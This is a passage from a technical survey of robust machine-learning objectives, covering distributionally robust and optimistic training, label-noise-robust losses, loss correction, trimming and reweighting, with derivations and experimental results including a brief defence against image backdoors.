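Lam's theorem holds only to leading order, and smaller terms can favour regularisation. If the true mean is 1, the ideal amount of shrinkage towards zero lowers the expected squared error by about 1% with 100 measurements, but by 20% with four. However, the ideal amount depends on the mean the trainer wants to estimate. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) shows that some adjustment can always beat ERM if the trainer may choose optimism as well as pessimism. Lam's expansion makes this plausible because the expected excess risk contains a small term proportional to $\lambda/n$, which the trainer can make negative by choosing the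 sign of $\lambda$. But Gotoh and colleagues also find that optimistic solutions are more sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution than ERM or DRO solutions.

Lam also assumes a smooth loss and a number of parameters that stays fixed as the sample grows, but these assumptions don't always hold. Lasso-type penalties help in high-dimensional problems where only a few inputs matter, and for some non-smooth losses the excess risk falls at a rate of $1/n$ with DRO but only $1/\sqrt n$ with ERM.

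*A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that DRO is the optimal way to turn data into decisions. The two results can both be true because they use different criteria. Lam ranks methods by the true loss of their models, while the optimality results for DRO concern the forecast of that loss and how often the true loss exceeds it. A reliable forecast matters to a trainer who has to promise an upper limit on the error rate, but a trainer who just wants few errors has no reason to give up ERM, at least without a shift. For learning under a shift, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* gives bounds that include a tradeoff between DRO's lower sensitivity to the shift and its regularisation penalty.

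### Adding noise and blending examples

ERM most needs correction when samples are small. For example, an investor who optimises over past returns tends to buy the assets whose returns the sample happens to overstate. Kuhn and colleagues credit Michaud (1989) with naming this the error maximisation effect. A neutral trainer can smooth the data and then minimise the average loss as before.

Vicinal risk minimisation does this by adding random noise to each input. For a linear model with squared loss and noise $\epsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature, the expected loss on one example is

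$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\beta^\top(x+\epsilon))^2\big]=(y-\beta^\top x)^2+\sigma^2\|\beta\|_2^2,$$

because the cross term has mean zero. The noise thus has exactly the effect of a ridge penalty, the standard penalty on squared coefficients. It is also much milder than an adversary. With a single coefficient of 2 and a residual of 1, noise of standard deviation 0.1 raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.04. An adversary who may move the input by 0.1 raises it to 1.44, since every move goes in the harmful direction and none cancel out.

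Mixup draws two examples and a random proportion $\lambda$, and trains on the blend $\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j$ with the label $\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$. In a linear model the residual of the blend is the same blend of the two residuals $r_i$ and $r_j$. Squaring and averaging over all pairs gives

$$R_{\text{Mixup}}=(1-2c)\,\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2c\,\bar r^{\,2},\qquad c=\mathbb{E}[\lambda(1-\lambda)],$$

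where $\bar r$ is the mean residual. Least squares with an intercept already makes $\bar r$ zero, so Hanselle and colleagues conclude that Mixup leaves the fitted model unchanged here. It does matter for curved models. The points $(0,0)$ and $(2,4)$ both lie on $y=x^2$, but their midpoint $(1,2)$ does not, and training on it pulls the curve towards a straight line. Hanselle and colleagues also construct a dataset on which Mixup changes a linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss. Whether this helps depends on whether the truth really is close to linear between examples.

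Hanselle and colleagues compared these methods with ERM and Wasserstein DRO on two tasks with a distribution shift. In one, an image classifier was trained on clean pictures and tested on pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions. In the other, a reward model was trained on judgments of which answer was more helpful and tested on predicting which was more harmless. They chose the settings on data without the shift.

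| Method | Error on corrupted images | Error on harmlessness judgments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.1% | 49.0% |
| Input noise | 25.0% | 38.8% |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 46.1% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 19.5% | 40.1% |

Averaging over noisy inputs did slightly better than worst-case training on the preference task, where ERM was barely better than guessing, but it helped very little on the images. So averaging can compete with DRO even under a shift, but not reliably.

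### Choosing the mixture of groups

If the trainer knows how the groups' shares will change, the neutral remedy is to reweight the groups. The objective is then $\sum_g w_gR_g$, where $R_g$ is the loss on group $g$ and $w_g$ is its expected share. A group that makes up 5% of the training data but will make up 20% of users gets four times its usual weight. When the future shares are unknown, equal weights are a common choice. On two of Sagawa and colleagues' three datasets, equal weights achieved most of the benefit of Group DRO.

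Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, argue that minimising the worst-group loss and minimising an average loss are more similar than they look. They prove that, under mild conditions, any local minimum of the worst-group loss is a stationary point of some weighted average of the group losses. With a neural network, this point may not be a minimum of the weighted average and could even be a maximum. But in that case, algorithms that alternate between updating the group weights and updating the model would also fail to find it. Słowik and Bottou therefore see no substantial practical difference between running such an algorithm and minimising the average over a well-chosen mixture of the groups.

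In one illustration, a linear classifier trained by ERM is correct for 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority group. Training with DRO changes these figures to 83% and 82%. The reported average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average counts both groups equally. If the majority made up 90% of users, overall accuracy would fall from about 93% to 83%. Whether DRO improves the classifier therefore depends on how much weight each group is given.

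The worst-group objective contains a value judgment too, because its goal is equal losses. If one group's photographs come from bad cameras, DRO will give up large gains on other groups for tiny gains on that one. Słowik and Bottou suggest first finding the lowest loss $r_g^*$ that the model can reach when trained for group $g$ alone, and then minimising the largest $R_g-r_g^*$. If some $r_g^*$ is already unacceptable, no weighting of the groups will fix it, and the trainer needs better data or a better model.

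They also think such reference losses may be easier to choose than mixture weights, which seems right. It is hard to predict how a weight of 0.3 will affect a group, and finding a good mixture can take as much work as DRO. Like Group DRO, reweighting loses its effect on a network that fits every training example perfectly. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) is even more pessimistic about reweighting.

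### Losses that uniform label noise leaves alone

Average-loss training can also survive a surprising number of wrong labels. Suppose there are $K$ classes, and with probability $\eta$ the recorded label is wrong and equally likely to be any of the other $K-1$. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, consider symmetric losses, whose sum over all possible labels is the same constant for every prediction:

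$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(h(x),k)=C.$$

With probability $1-\eta$, an example contributes its clean loss. Otherwise it contributes, on average, the mean loss over the wrong labels, which is $(C-\ell(h(x),y))/(K-1)$. The risk under noise is therefore

$$R_\eta=(1-\eta)R+\eta\,\frac{C-R}{K-1}=\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)R+\frac{\eta C}{K-1}.$$

Noise only rescales the clean risk and adds a constant. If $\eta<(K-1)/K$, the factor multiplying $R$ is positive, so the same model minimises the clean and noisy risks.

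With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the factor is $1-4/9=5/9$. One symmetric loss is $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. This is the mean absolute error, up to a factor of 2, and its constant is $C=9$. The noisy risk is then $\frac59R+0.4$. Models with clean risks of 0.1 and 0.2 have noisy risks of about 0.456 and 0.511, so the better model still has the lower risk. But the gap is only five ninths as large, and telling the two models apart takes roughly three times as many examples. At 90% noise the gap vanishes, because every label is then equally likely whatever the true label is.

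The result is weaker for other kinds of noise. If the noise rate varies between inputs but the wrong labels remain equally likely, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the minimiser stays the same when the best clean risk is zero. When it is some $\rho>0$, they guarantee only that training on the noisy labels gives a clean risk of at most $\rho/(1-K\eta_{\max}/(K-1))$, where $\eta_{\max}$ is the highest noise rate. With ten classes and a maximum rate of 40%, this bound is $1.8\rho$. If the noise depends on the class, they again assume that the best clean risk is zero, and that in every class the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one.

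Mean absolute error is also slow to train. The standard loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which isn't symmetric. The gradient of mean absolute error with respect to the recorded class's score is $p_y$ times that of cross-entropy, so with 100 classes it is about a hundredth as large at the start of training. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes the usual compromise, a weighted average of a robust loss and cross-entropy.

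Convexity, which makes training easier, leaves little choice. In a symmetric loss, the loss for one label equals $C$ minus the losses for all the others. If every one of them is convex, each is also concave, and so it must be linear. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove that if the loss treats all classes alike and never rises with the correct class's score, the only non-trivial candidate, up to constants, is the unhinged loss

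$$-z_y+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the model's score for class $k$. This loss can fall without limit, so something else has to keep the scores in check. Lemire Paquin and colleagues propose two losses that move gradually between it and mean absolute error, and report results competitive with earlier robust losses.

Cross-entropy fails here because a large network can memorise the wrong labels in a limited training set. With unlimited data and 40% uniform noise over ten classes, a network trained with cross-entropy would give an unambiguous image a probability of 0.6 for the right class and about 0.044 for each of the others, so it would still predict the right class.

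### Correcting the loss with a noise matrix

A trainer who knows how the labels go wrong can correct for it directly. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability of recording class $i$ as class $j$, and collect these numbers in a matrix $T$. The aim is a corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ whose average over the noise equals the clean loss $\ell$. Writing both as vectors with one entry per label, this means

$$T\tilde\ell=\ell,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde\ell=T^{-1}\ell.$$

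As Lemire Paquin and colleagues recount, Natarajan and colleagues proposed loss correction for two classes in 2013, and Patrini and colleagues extended it to more classes using an estimated matrix.

Take a clinic whose records miss 40% of sick patients but never list a healthy patient as sick. The loss for a "healthy" record stays as it is, and the loss for a "sick" record becomes

$$\tilde\ell(\text{sick})=\frac{\ell(\text{sick})-0.4\,\ell(\text{healthy})}{0.6}.$$

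A truly sick patient is recorded as "healthy" 40% of the time and "sick" 60% of the time, and the average corrected loss is exactly $\ell(\text{sick})$.

If the clinic assumes a miss rate of $\hat q$ instead, training proceeds as if a patient whose true chance of illness is $p$ had a chance of $0.6p/(1-\hat q)$. This moves the point at which the model predicts illness:

| Assumed miss rate (true rate 40%) | Multiplier on the chance of illness | Model predicts illness above a true chance of |
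|---|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 0.6 | 83% |
| 20% | 0.75 | 67% |
| 40% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |

An estimate that is too low removes only part of the noise, while one that is too high creates a bias in the other direction. In the last row, patients with a true chance above two thirds get an implied chance of more than 100%, and with cross-entropy the corrected objective then has no minimum. Even with the right matrix, the corrected loss on a single "sick" record can fall without limit, which a flexible network may exploit. A safer variant, which still needs the right matrix, leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies the model's predicted probabilities by $T^\top$ before comparing them with the recorded labels.

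Estimating the matrix from noisy data alone requires further assumptions. It is especially hard when the noise depends on the input, because every input then has its own matrix and usually only one label.

### Training as if the labels were right

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, defend doing nothing about the noise at all. Their theory compares the clean label probabilities $p(x)$ with the noisy ones $\tilde p(x)$ through a quantity they call relative signal strength:

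$$M(x)=\min_j\frac{\max_i\tilde p_i(x)-\tilde p_j(x)}{\max_i p_i(x)-p_j(x)}.$$

The signal strength compares how far the most likely label is ahead of each label $j$ with and without noise. If the clean probabilities are $(0,1,0)$ and the noisy ones are $(0.3,0.6,0.1)$, the signal strength is $0.6-0.3=0.3$. If noise changes which label is most likely, the signal strength is zero.

Suppose the strength exceeds $\kappa$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. For a classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the noisy training labels, Zhu and colleagues show that the expected error exceeds the best possible by at most

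$$\varepsilon+\tilde O\Big(\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac Vn}\Big),$$

where $V$ measures the complexity of the model class and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method can guarantee much less than this over all such problems. This is a worst-case argument for an average-case objective, and it has a worst-case argument's blind spot. A trainer who knows the noise matrix doesn't face all such problems, and may do much better.

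Zhu and colleagues also work out when noise leaves the most likely label unchanged for every input. If the clean classes don't overlap, each class only has to keep its correct label more often than it gets any particular wrong one. If the classes can overlap in any way, the noise must be uniform over the wrong labels, at a rate below $(K-1)/K$ for $K$ classes. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network was 98.0% accurate with half the labels wrong and 91.3% accurate with 80% wrong. At the theoretical limit of 90%, its accuracy fell to 9.1%.

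Larger networks memorise the noise, so Zhu and colleagues fitted only an ordinary linear classifier to the noisy labels, using features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They chose the classifier's settings by cross-validation on the same noisy labels. They tested this on CIFAR-N, a set of small photographs with real annotators' mistakes. In the noisiest ten-class version, about 40% of the labels are wrong.

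| Method | Ten classes, worst labels | Hundred classes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear classifier on features learned from the CIFAR images alone | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| ProMix, a specialised method for noisy labels | 96.3% | 73.8% |

With DINOv2, ignoring the noise beat the leading specialised methods on five of the six sets of labels, but the second row suggests that much of this gain comes from the features. Zhu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing four robust methods, including mean absolute error, against plain cross-entropy on the same features. The best of the four gained about one percentage point on the worst ten-class labels, and all four did slightly worse than cross-entropy on the hundred-class labels. This is good evidence that robust losses add little when the features are strong.

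The approach fails if the noisy labels change the features. Fine-tuning a smaller DINOv2 model raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean labels, but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the worst ones. High rates of noise that depends on the image are also a problem. With synthetic noise of this kind, accuracy fell from 98.2% at a 30% noise rate to 74.7% at 50%.

Overlapping classes are another weak point. With DINOv2 features and clean labels, the linear classifier gets over 99% of the ten-class images right, so nearly every image has one clear label that noise has to outweigh. Medical outcomes are rarely so clear. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (*Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, 2025) took five clinical datasets, treated their labels as correct, and flipped 40% of the positive ones, as in the clinic above. They trained logistic regression models, either ignoring the noise or correcting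 the loss with the true noise rate.

| Dataset | Error, ignoring noise | Error, corrected loss | Regret, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock (eICU) | 41.0% | 24.3% | 19.7% |
| Shock (MIMIC) | 34.9% | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| Lung cancer | 43.0% | 31.1% | 19.7% |
| Mortality | 33.2% | 19.4% | 19.5% |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill adults) | 44.2% | 33.9% | 19.6% |

Ignoring one-sided label noise makes the model miss patients whose chance of illness is high but not overwhelming. Correcting for the noise prevents most of these misses.

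### Mistakes that individuals cannot foresee

Nagaraj and colleagues' main objection also applies to the corrected models. Even if a model is accurate on average, nobody can tell which of its apparent successes are real, and individual patients face what they call a lottery of mistakes. They count a regret whenever the available labels make a wrong prediction look right or a right one look wrong. The last column of the table shows that correcting the loss did not reduce regret.

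Label noise also exposes many more people to possible mistakes than it actually affects. When only 5% of positive labels were flipped, regret affected 2% to 3% of patients, but more than half were exposed to the uncertainty because any negative record might have been a missed positive.

This is less damaging to the average than it first appears, because worst-case and best-case trainers face the same problem. When a model ignores noise in a two-class problem, whether a prediction looks correct differs from whether it is correct exactly when the recorded label is wrong, whatever the model predicts. No choice of training objective could therefore lower regret in this sense. Correcting for noise does change the kind of mistake, though. In the lung cancer data, it cut the share of wrong predictions that looked right from 23.4% to 11.3%, but more correct predictions looked wrong. That tradeoff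 is an improvement for a doctor deciding whom to send home.

The objection does show that low average error is no reason to trust a particular prediction. Nagaraj and colleagues propose finding doubtful cases by drawing many plausible versions of the clean labels, training a model on each, and counting how often the prediction for a patient conflicts with the plausible label. On the MIMIC data with 20% noise, withholding predictions for the most ambiguous 40% of cases reduced the error on the rest by 6.6% compared with withholding the model's least confident predictions. The method needs a correct model of the noise to generate the plausible labels, so a clinic that misjudges its miss rate will also misjudge which predictions are doubtful.

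## The case for the best case

Optimistic training chooses the model and the data distribution jointly, so examples that the model cannot fit lose their influence. It only requires that the wrong examples be hard to fit together with the right ones, whereas correcting the loss requires knowing how the labels go wrong.

Blanchet and colleagues base the argument for this on timing. When training starts, the contamination has already happened, so the trainer can try to undo it. They collect the distributions that the clean data might have had in a rectification set $\mathcal{R}$, which becomes the ambiguity set for DFO. To see why this might lead back to the truth, suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution is bad:

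$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P^*+\varepsilon B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P^*\le\frac{P_{\text{train}}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

We can therefore obtain the clean distribution by deleting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution and rescaling the rest. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains every distribution that can be obtained this way, then $\min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}} R(h;Q)\le R(h;P^*)$ for every model $h$. DFO thus minimises a lower bound on the clean risk, whereas DRO minimises an upper bound on the deployment risk.

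A lower bound guarantees nothing by itself, since a bad model may also have a low one. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, therefore assume that after the best deletion, the right model has a clearly lower loss than any model whose overall loss differs noticeably from its own. This is plausible if the correct examples follow one rule and the wrong ones have little in common, but much less so if the wrong examples follow a rule of their own.

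Royset, Chen and Eckstrand (2023), in *Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations*, show how little contamination it takes to spoil a decision based on an average. A newsvendor buys papers for \$1, sells them for \$2, and cannot afford a loss on any day. Demand is two papers on a quarter of days and three on the rest. The best order is three, which costs \$3 and brings in at least \$4. If the records wrongly include one day with a demand of one, an order of three would have lost \$1 that day. The newsvendor therefore orders two, and the expected profit falls from \$2.50 to \$2, however long the records are. A worst-case objective can't help, because no order looks better under it than under the records. A best-case objective allows the newsvendor to remove a little probability from the records for a small penalty, which is enough to discard the false day and order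 three.

### Dropping the worst-fitting examples

Suppose the trainer may delete a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ examples. In terms of weights, the best case is

$$\min_q\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\ell_i\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)n},\;\;\sum_i q_i=1.$$

If one example has some weight while another with a lower loss is below its cap, moving weight from the former to the latter reduces the objective. The best weights therefore fill up the examples with the lowest losses first. If $k=(1-\varepsilon)n$ is a whole number, the result is the trimmed loss, the average of the $k$ smallest losses:

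$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\ell_{(i)},\qquad \ell_{(1)}\le\dots\le\ell_{(n)}.$$

Otherwise, one example at the boundary gets a partial weight, as *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) proves.

These are the same weights that the CVaR adversary may choose when $\alpha=1-\varepsilon$. *Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (Jiang and Xie, 2024) therefore calls the trimmed loss favourable CVaR. At the ERM estimate of 2 for the records 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the average loss is 16, CVaR over four fifths of the data is 19, and the trimmed loss is 4. The difference can be far larger when losses have very heavy tails. If they follow the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, the average and CVaR are both infinite, but the average of the lowest 90% is about 1.3.

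Minimising the trimmed loss exactly means searching over subsets of the data. There are about 17 trillion ways to drop 10 examples out of 100, and the problem is hard even for linear regression. Shen and Sanghavi alternate between the two minimisations instead:

1. Fit the model to all the examples.
2. Rank the examples by their current loss.
3. Discard the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses.
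4. Refit the model to the rest.
5. Return to step 2, ranking all the examples again, including those discarded earlier.

If each refit is exact, no step can increase the trimmed loss. For linear regression with corrupted outputs, Shen and Sanghavi prove that the distance to the true coefficients at least halves in every round, apart from an error due to ordinary measurement noise. The result requires enough clean examples, and the trainer must keep fewer examples than there are clean ones. The remaining error does not vanish as the sample grows, so the method is inconsistent, but it comes close to the true coefficients when measurement noise is small.

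A large network can eventually fit the wrong labels too, which would make the ranking useless. But Shen and Sanghavi observed that early in training, networks are more accurate on clean examples than on bad ones, so in the first few rounds they stopped training early. The table shows the test accuracy they got on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Random errors can change a label to any other class, while systematic errors always change a given class to the same wrong one.

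| Labels | Ordinary training | Iterative trimming | Training on the clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong, random | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| 50% wrong, random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 70% wrong, random | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| 10% wrong, systematic | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 40% wrong, systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |

Trimming recovered most of the lost accuracy except at the highest noise rate. The conditions were favourable because Shen and Sanghavi set the fraction of examples to keep five percentage points below the true share of clean labels.

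They also tested the method against a backdoor attack, in which an attacker adds a few watermarked images with a chosen wrong label so that the trained model mislabels anything with the watermark. In four attacks on ordinary training, the model gave the attacker's label to 96% to 98% of watermarked test images. Trimming 2% of the training data reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy on normal images. The method performed poorly without early stopping.

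### Paying to discard an example

Instead of fixing how many examples to drop, the trainer can set a price $c$ for dropping one. Each example then has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and its contribution to the objective is

$$\min_{0\le w\le1}\{w\,\ell+c(1-w)\}=\min(\ell,c).$$

The expression is linear in $w$, so its minimum is at an endpoint. The trainer keeps the example if its loss is below $c$, and otherwise discards it and incurs a penalty of $c$. A loss capped at $c$ is therefore a best-case objective with a penalty for discarding. If every example's loss is below $c$, the trainer discards nothing, whereas trimming always removes its quota.

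Statisticians had used both devices long before anyone called them DFO. Jiang and Xie show that it recovers these estimators, among others:

- Least trimmed squares averages the $k$ smallest squared residuals.
- Winsorised regression keeps every example but replaces any squared residual above the $k$th smallest with that value.
- The Huber-skip estimator minimises the average of $\min(r_i^2,H)$ for a fixed ceiling $H$.

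For least trimmed squares, the ambiguity set is the simple set of weights above. For the other two, Jiang and Xie use a set that depends on the model, in which each squared residual may stay as it is or move to the ceiling. This is mathematically valid but a weaker justification, because such a set restates the estimator and gives little information about what the clean data might have been. In *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize these sets as artificially constructed to cover existing estimators.

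### Generalised cross-entropy

A sharp ceiling has an awkward consequence for neural networks: above it the gradient is zero. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, use a loss that levels off gradually,

$$L_q=\frac{1-p^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le1,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes cross-entropy, $-\log p$, and at $q=1$ it is $1-p$, or mean absolute error. Differentiating gives

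$$\nabla L_q=-p^{q-1}\nabla p=p^q\,\nabla(-\log p).$$

The gradient of the generalized cross-entropy loss is the cross-entropy gradient times $p^q$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the example's label. With $q=0.7$, an example keeps 93% of its cross-entropy gradient when $p=0.9$, but only 4% when $p=0.01$.

This too is a best case with a price on discarding, but the price now rises smoothly as the weight falls:

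$$L_q=\min_{0\le w\le1}\Big\{w(-\log p)+\frac{1-w+w\log w}{q}\Big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w=p^q$, so the factor in the gradient is the weight that an optimist would choose. The penalty is zero for keeping an example at full weight and $1/q$ for removing it completely.

The exponent $q$ trades robustness against ease of training. With uniform label noise at rate $\eta$ and $K$ classes, Zhang and Sabuncu show that the minimiser of the noisy risk has a clean risk above the best possible by at most

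$$\frac{\eta\,(K^{1-q}-1)}{q\,(K-1-\eta K)}.$$

For ten classes and 40% noise, this is about 1.07 at $q=0.3$, 0.11 at $q=0.7$ and zero at $q=1$. But when Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on clean CIFAR-100 data with mean absolute error, its test accuracy never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 passes through the data. With cross-entropy, the network reached 39.9% after seven passes. Examples with a low $p$ include the mislabeled ones, but also those the network hasn't learned yet.

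Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a version that caps the loss, so that an example is ignored whenever $p$ is at most 0.5. With ten classes, an untrained network gives most labels a probability of around 0.1, so this rule would discard nearly every example at the start of training, and they warn against pruning that early.

### Rockafellian relaxation

Royset and colleagues let the trainer change the example weights at a price. A Rockafellian, named after the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar, is a function of both the decision and a perturbation of the problem, and it equals the original objective when the perturbation is zero. Here the perturbation $u_i$ changes the weight of example $i$, and in the notation of Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, the objective is

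$$\min_h\min_u\;\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac1n+u_i\Big)\ell_i+\frac\gamma2\sum_{i=1}^n|u_i|,$$

where the new weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. Moving an amount $m$ of weight from example $i$ to the best-fitting example lowers the loss by $m(\ell_i-\ell_{\min})$ and costs $\gamma m$. The best solution for a fixed model therefore removes every example whose loss is more than $\gamma$ above the lowest one. Since only differences in loss count, an untrained network with similar losses everywhere discards nothing.

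Royset and colleagues tested their method on the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 from the MNIST dataset, after changing some of the labels to random wrong ones. They alternated between ten passes of ordinary training on the weighted data and an update that moved the images' weights halfway to their new optimum. Their penalty corresponds to $\gamma=0.8$. With this value, once the best-fitting images have almost no loss, the rule removes images whose recorded label the model gives a probability below about 45%.

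| Wrong labels | ERM, stopped by validation | ERM, best test accuracy at any point | Rockafellian relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 42.1% | 50.4% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 73.8% | 80.9% | 97.3% |
| 50% | 94.9% | 95.3% | 99.0% |
| 25% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% |

The gain is very large at 60% label noise and disappears at 10%. At 65% noise, the correct label is barely more common than either wrong one (35% against 32.5% each), so even a result of 72.2% is impressive.

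At that noise level, the final weights removed 10,197 of the 12,104 mislabelled images, along with 1,384 of the 6,519 correct ones. The share of wrong labels fell from 65% among all the images to 27% among those that kept their weight. The freed weight, about 62% of the total, went mostly to two images, one of them mislabelled. This probably does little damage, because an image with almost no loss has almost no gradient.

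Royset and colleagues conclude that it seems prudent to use the relaxation whatever the noise level, since nobody knows the level in practice. Their other image experiment does not support this advice. On three CIFAR classes with 10% wrong labels, ERM reached 80.5% accuracy, while the relaxation reached 74.7% with default settings and 78.5% after tuning. On film reviews, the relaxation did slightly better than ERM even with no added noise, and its clearest advantage was stability. With 40% wrong labels, its accuracy stayed at 89%, whereas ERM's fell to 70% if training continued too long.

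Chen and colleagues compared the same kind of reweighting with generalised cross-entropy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and gave the reweighting algorithm the true noise rate.

| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, reweighted | Generalised cross-entropy | Squared error | Squared error, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.9% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 91.8% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 87.0% | 90.4% | 89.7% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
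| 30% | 81.9% | 88.5% | 89.6% | 86.3% | 90.0% |

Reweighted squared error had the highest accuracy at every noise level, though its lead at 30% is within the variation between runs. Generalised cross-entropy was nearly as accurate without using the noise rate. Adding reweighting to mean absolute error lowered accuracy at 10% and 30% noise, so combining two optimistic methods was not reliably better than using one.

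### Moving outliers back

If a recording error leaves an example partly informative, the trainer may prefer to repair it. (For labels, the equivalent is to consider several possible labels for the same input.) Blanchet and colleagues' *Automatic Outlier Rectification* allows every distribution that the trainer can reach by moving data points within a total budget $\delta$. Moving a point a distance $d$ uses $d^r$ of this budget, and the crucial choice is to take $r$ below 1.

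Moving one point by 100 units has a cost of 10 when $r=\frac12$, the same as moving ten points by one unit each, and a cost of 10,000 when $r=2$, the same as moving ten thousand points by one unit each. The squared cost therefore favours small changes to all the data, while the square-root cost favours a few long moves. In a simulated regression, the squared cost moved clean and corrupted points towards each other and gave the wrong line at any budget, whereas the square-root cost moved only the outliers.

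Estimating a single number $\theta$ with absolute loss shows why. A duality theorem turns the best case into

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min_z\big[\,|\theta-z|+\lambda|z-z_i|^r\,\big]-\lambda\delta\Big\},$$

so each point faces the same price $\lambda$ for moving. A point at distance $D$ from $\theta$ that moves a distance $t$ towards it contributes $D-t+\lambda t^r$. For $r<1$ this is concave in $t$, so the minimum is at $t=0$ or $t=D$. The point goes all the way to $\theta$ if $D^{1-r}>\lambda$, and otherwise it stays where it is. The farthest points thus lose all their loss and the others keep theirs, apart from one point at the boundary. For this problem, then, moving outliers amounts to a form of trimming in which the budget $\delta$, chosen by cross-validation, replaces $\varepsilon$.

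Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on real option prices, which traders use to infer how volatile the market expects an asset to be at different prices and dates. These estimates form a surface that should be smooth, but odd quotes distort it. The method's surfaces were 30.4% smoother than the baselines', and their average percentage error was 6.3% lower. Smoothness alone would be weak evidence, because any heavy smoothing achieves it, but that would not normally reduce the error as well.

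### Objections and replies

The minimum of several convex functions is usually not convex, so DFO can make an easy training problem hard. In the 2021 version of *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, Jiang and Xie note that DFO is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. In *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (2024), they report that the problems can still be written as mixed-integer convex programs. For trimming, this means adding a yes-or-no variable for each example, and standard solvers can handle the result. This approach is useful for planning problems with modest amounts of data, but not for training a network on millions of images. Losing convexity matters less for networks, though, because their ordinary training is already non-convex.

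Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, instead put the optimistic loss inside a pessimistic objective. They point out that generalised cross-entropy is non-convex in the model's class scores and tends to underfit difficult datasets. They keep the same family of losses but minimise the worst case over label distributions that roughly match the average features of the training data. They also replace softmax, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, with one suited to the chosen loss. The new objective is convex in the scores and gives an upper bound on the error rate when the true distribution is one of those considered. On benchmark datasets, they report strong accuracy, faster convergence and better-calibrated probabilities, especially with noisy labels.

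Non-convexity also makes the answer depend on the starting point. Suppose the alternating algorithm must drop two of the records 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. Starting from the mean, 4, it drops both 10s and refits to 0, which fits the other three records perfectly. Starting from 6, it drops two zeros and refits to 6.67. The zeros are still the farthest records, so it stops there, with an average loss of 22. Shen and Sanghavi prove that, on data that mix several linear rules, the algorithm similarly finds whichever rule it starts close enough to.

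Early mistakes can also reinforce themselves. An example with zero weight has no gradient, so training can't use it to correct the mistake that led to its removal. Rare but correct examples are especially exposed. Shen and Sanghavi restart the network from random parameters in every round, which makes it harder to get stuck. Royset and colleagues' half-steps also allow recovery. In their MNIST run with 65% wrong labels, the second update left nearly 90% of the correctly labelled images with reduced weight, but by the end 79% of the correctly labelled images had their normal weight again. The sorting improved during this run, with mislabelled images making up 79% of those down-weighted at the first update and 88% of those finally removed.

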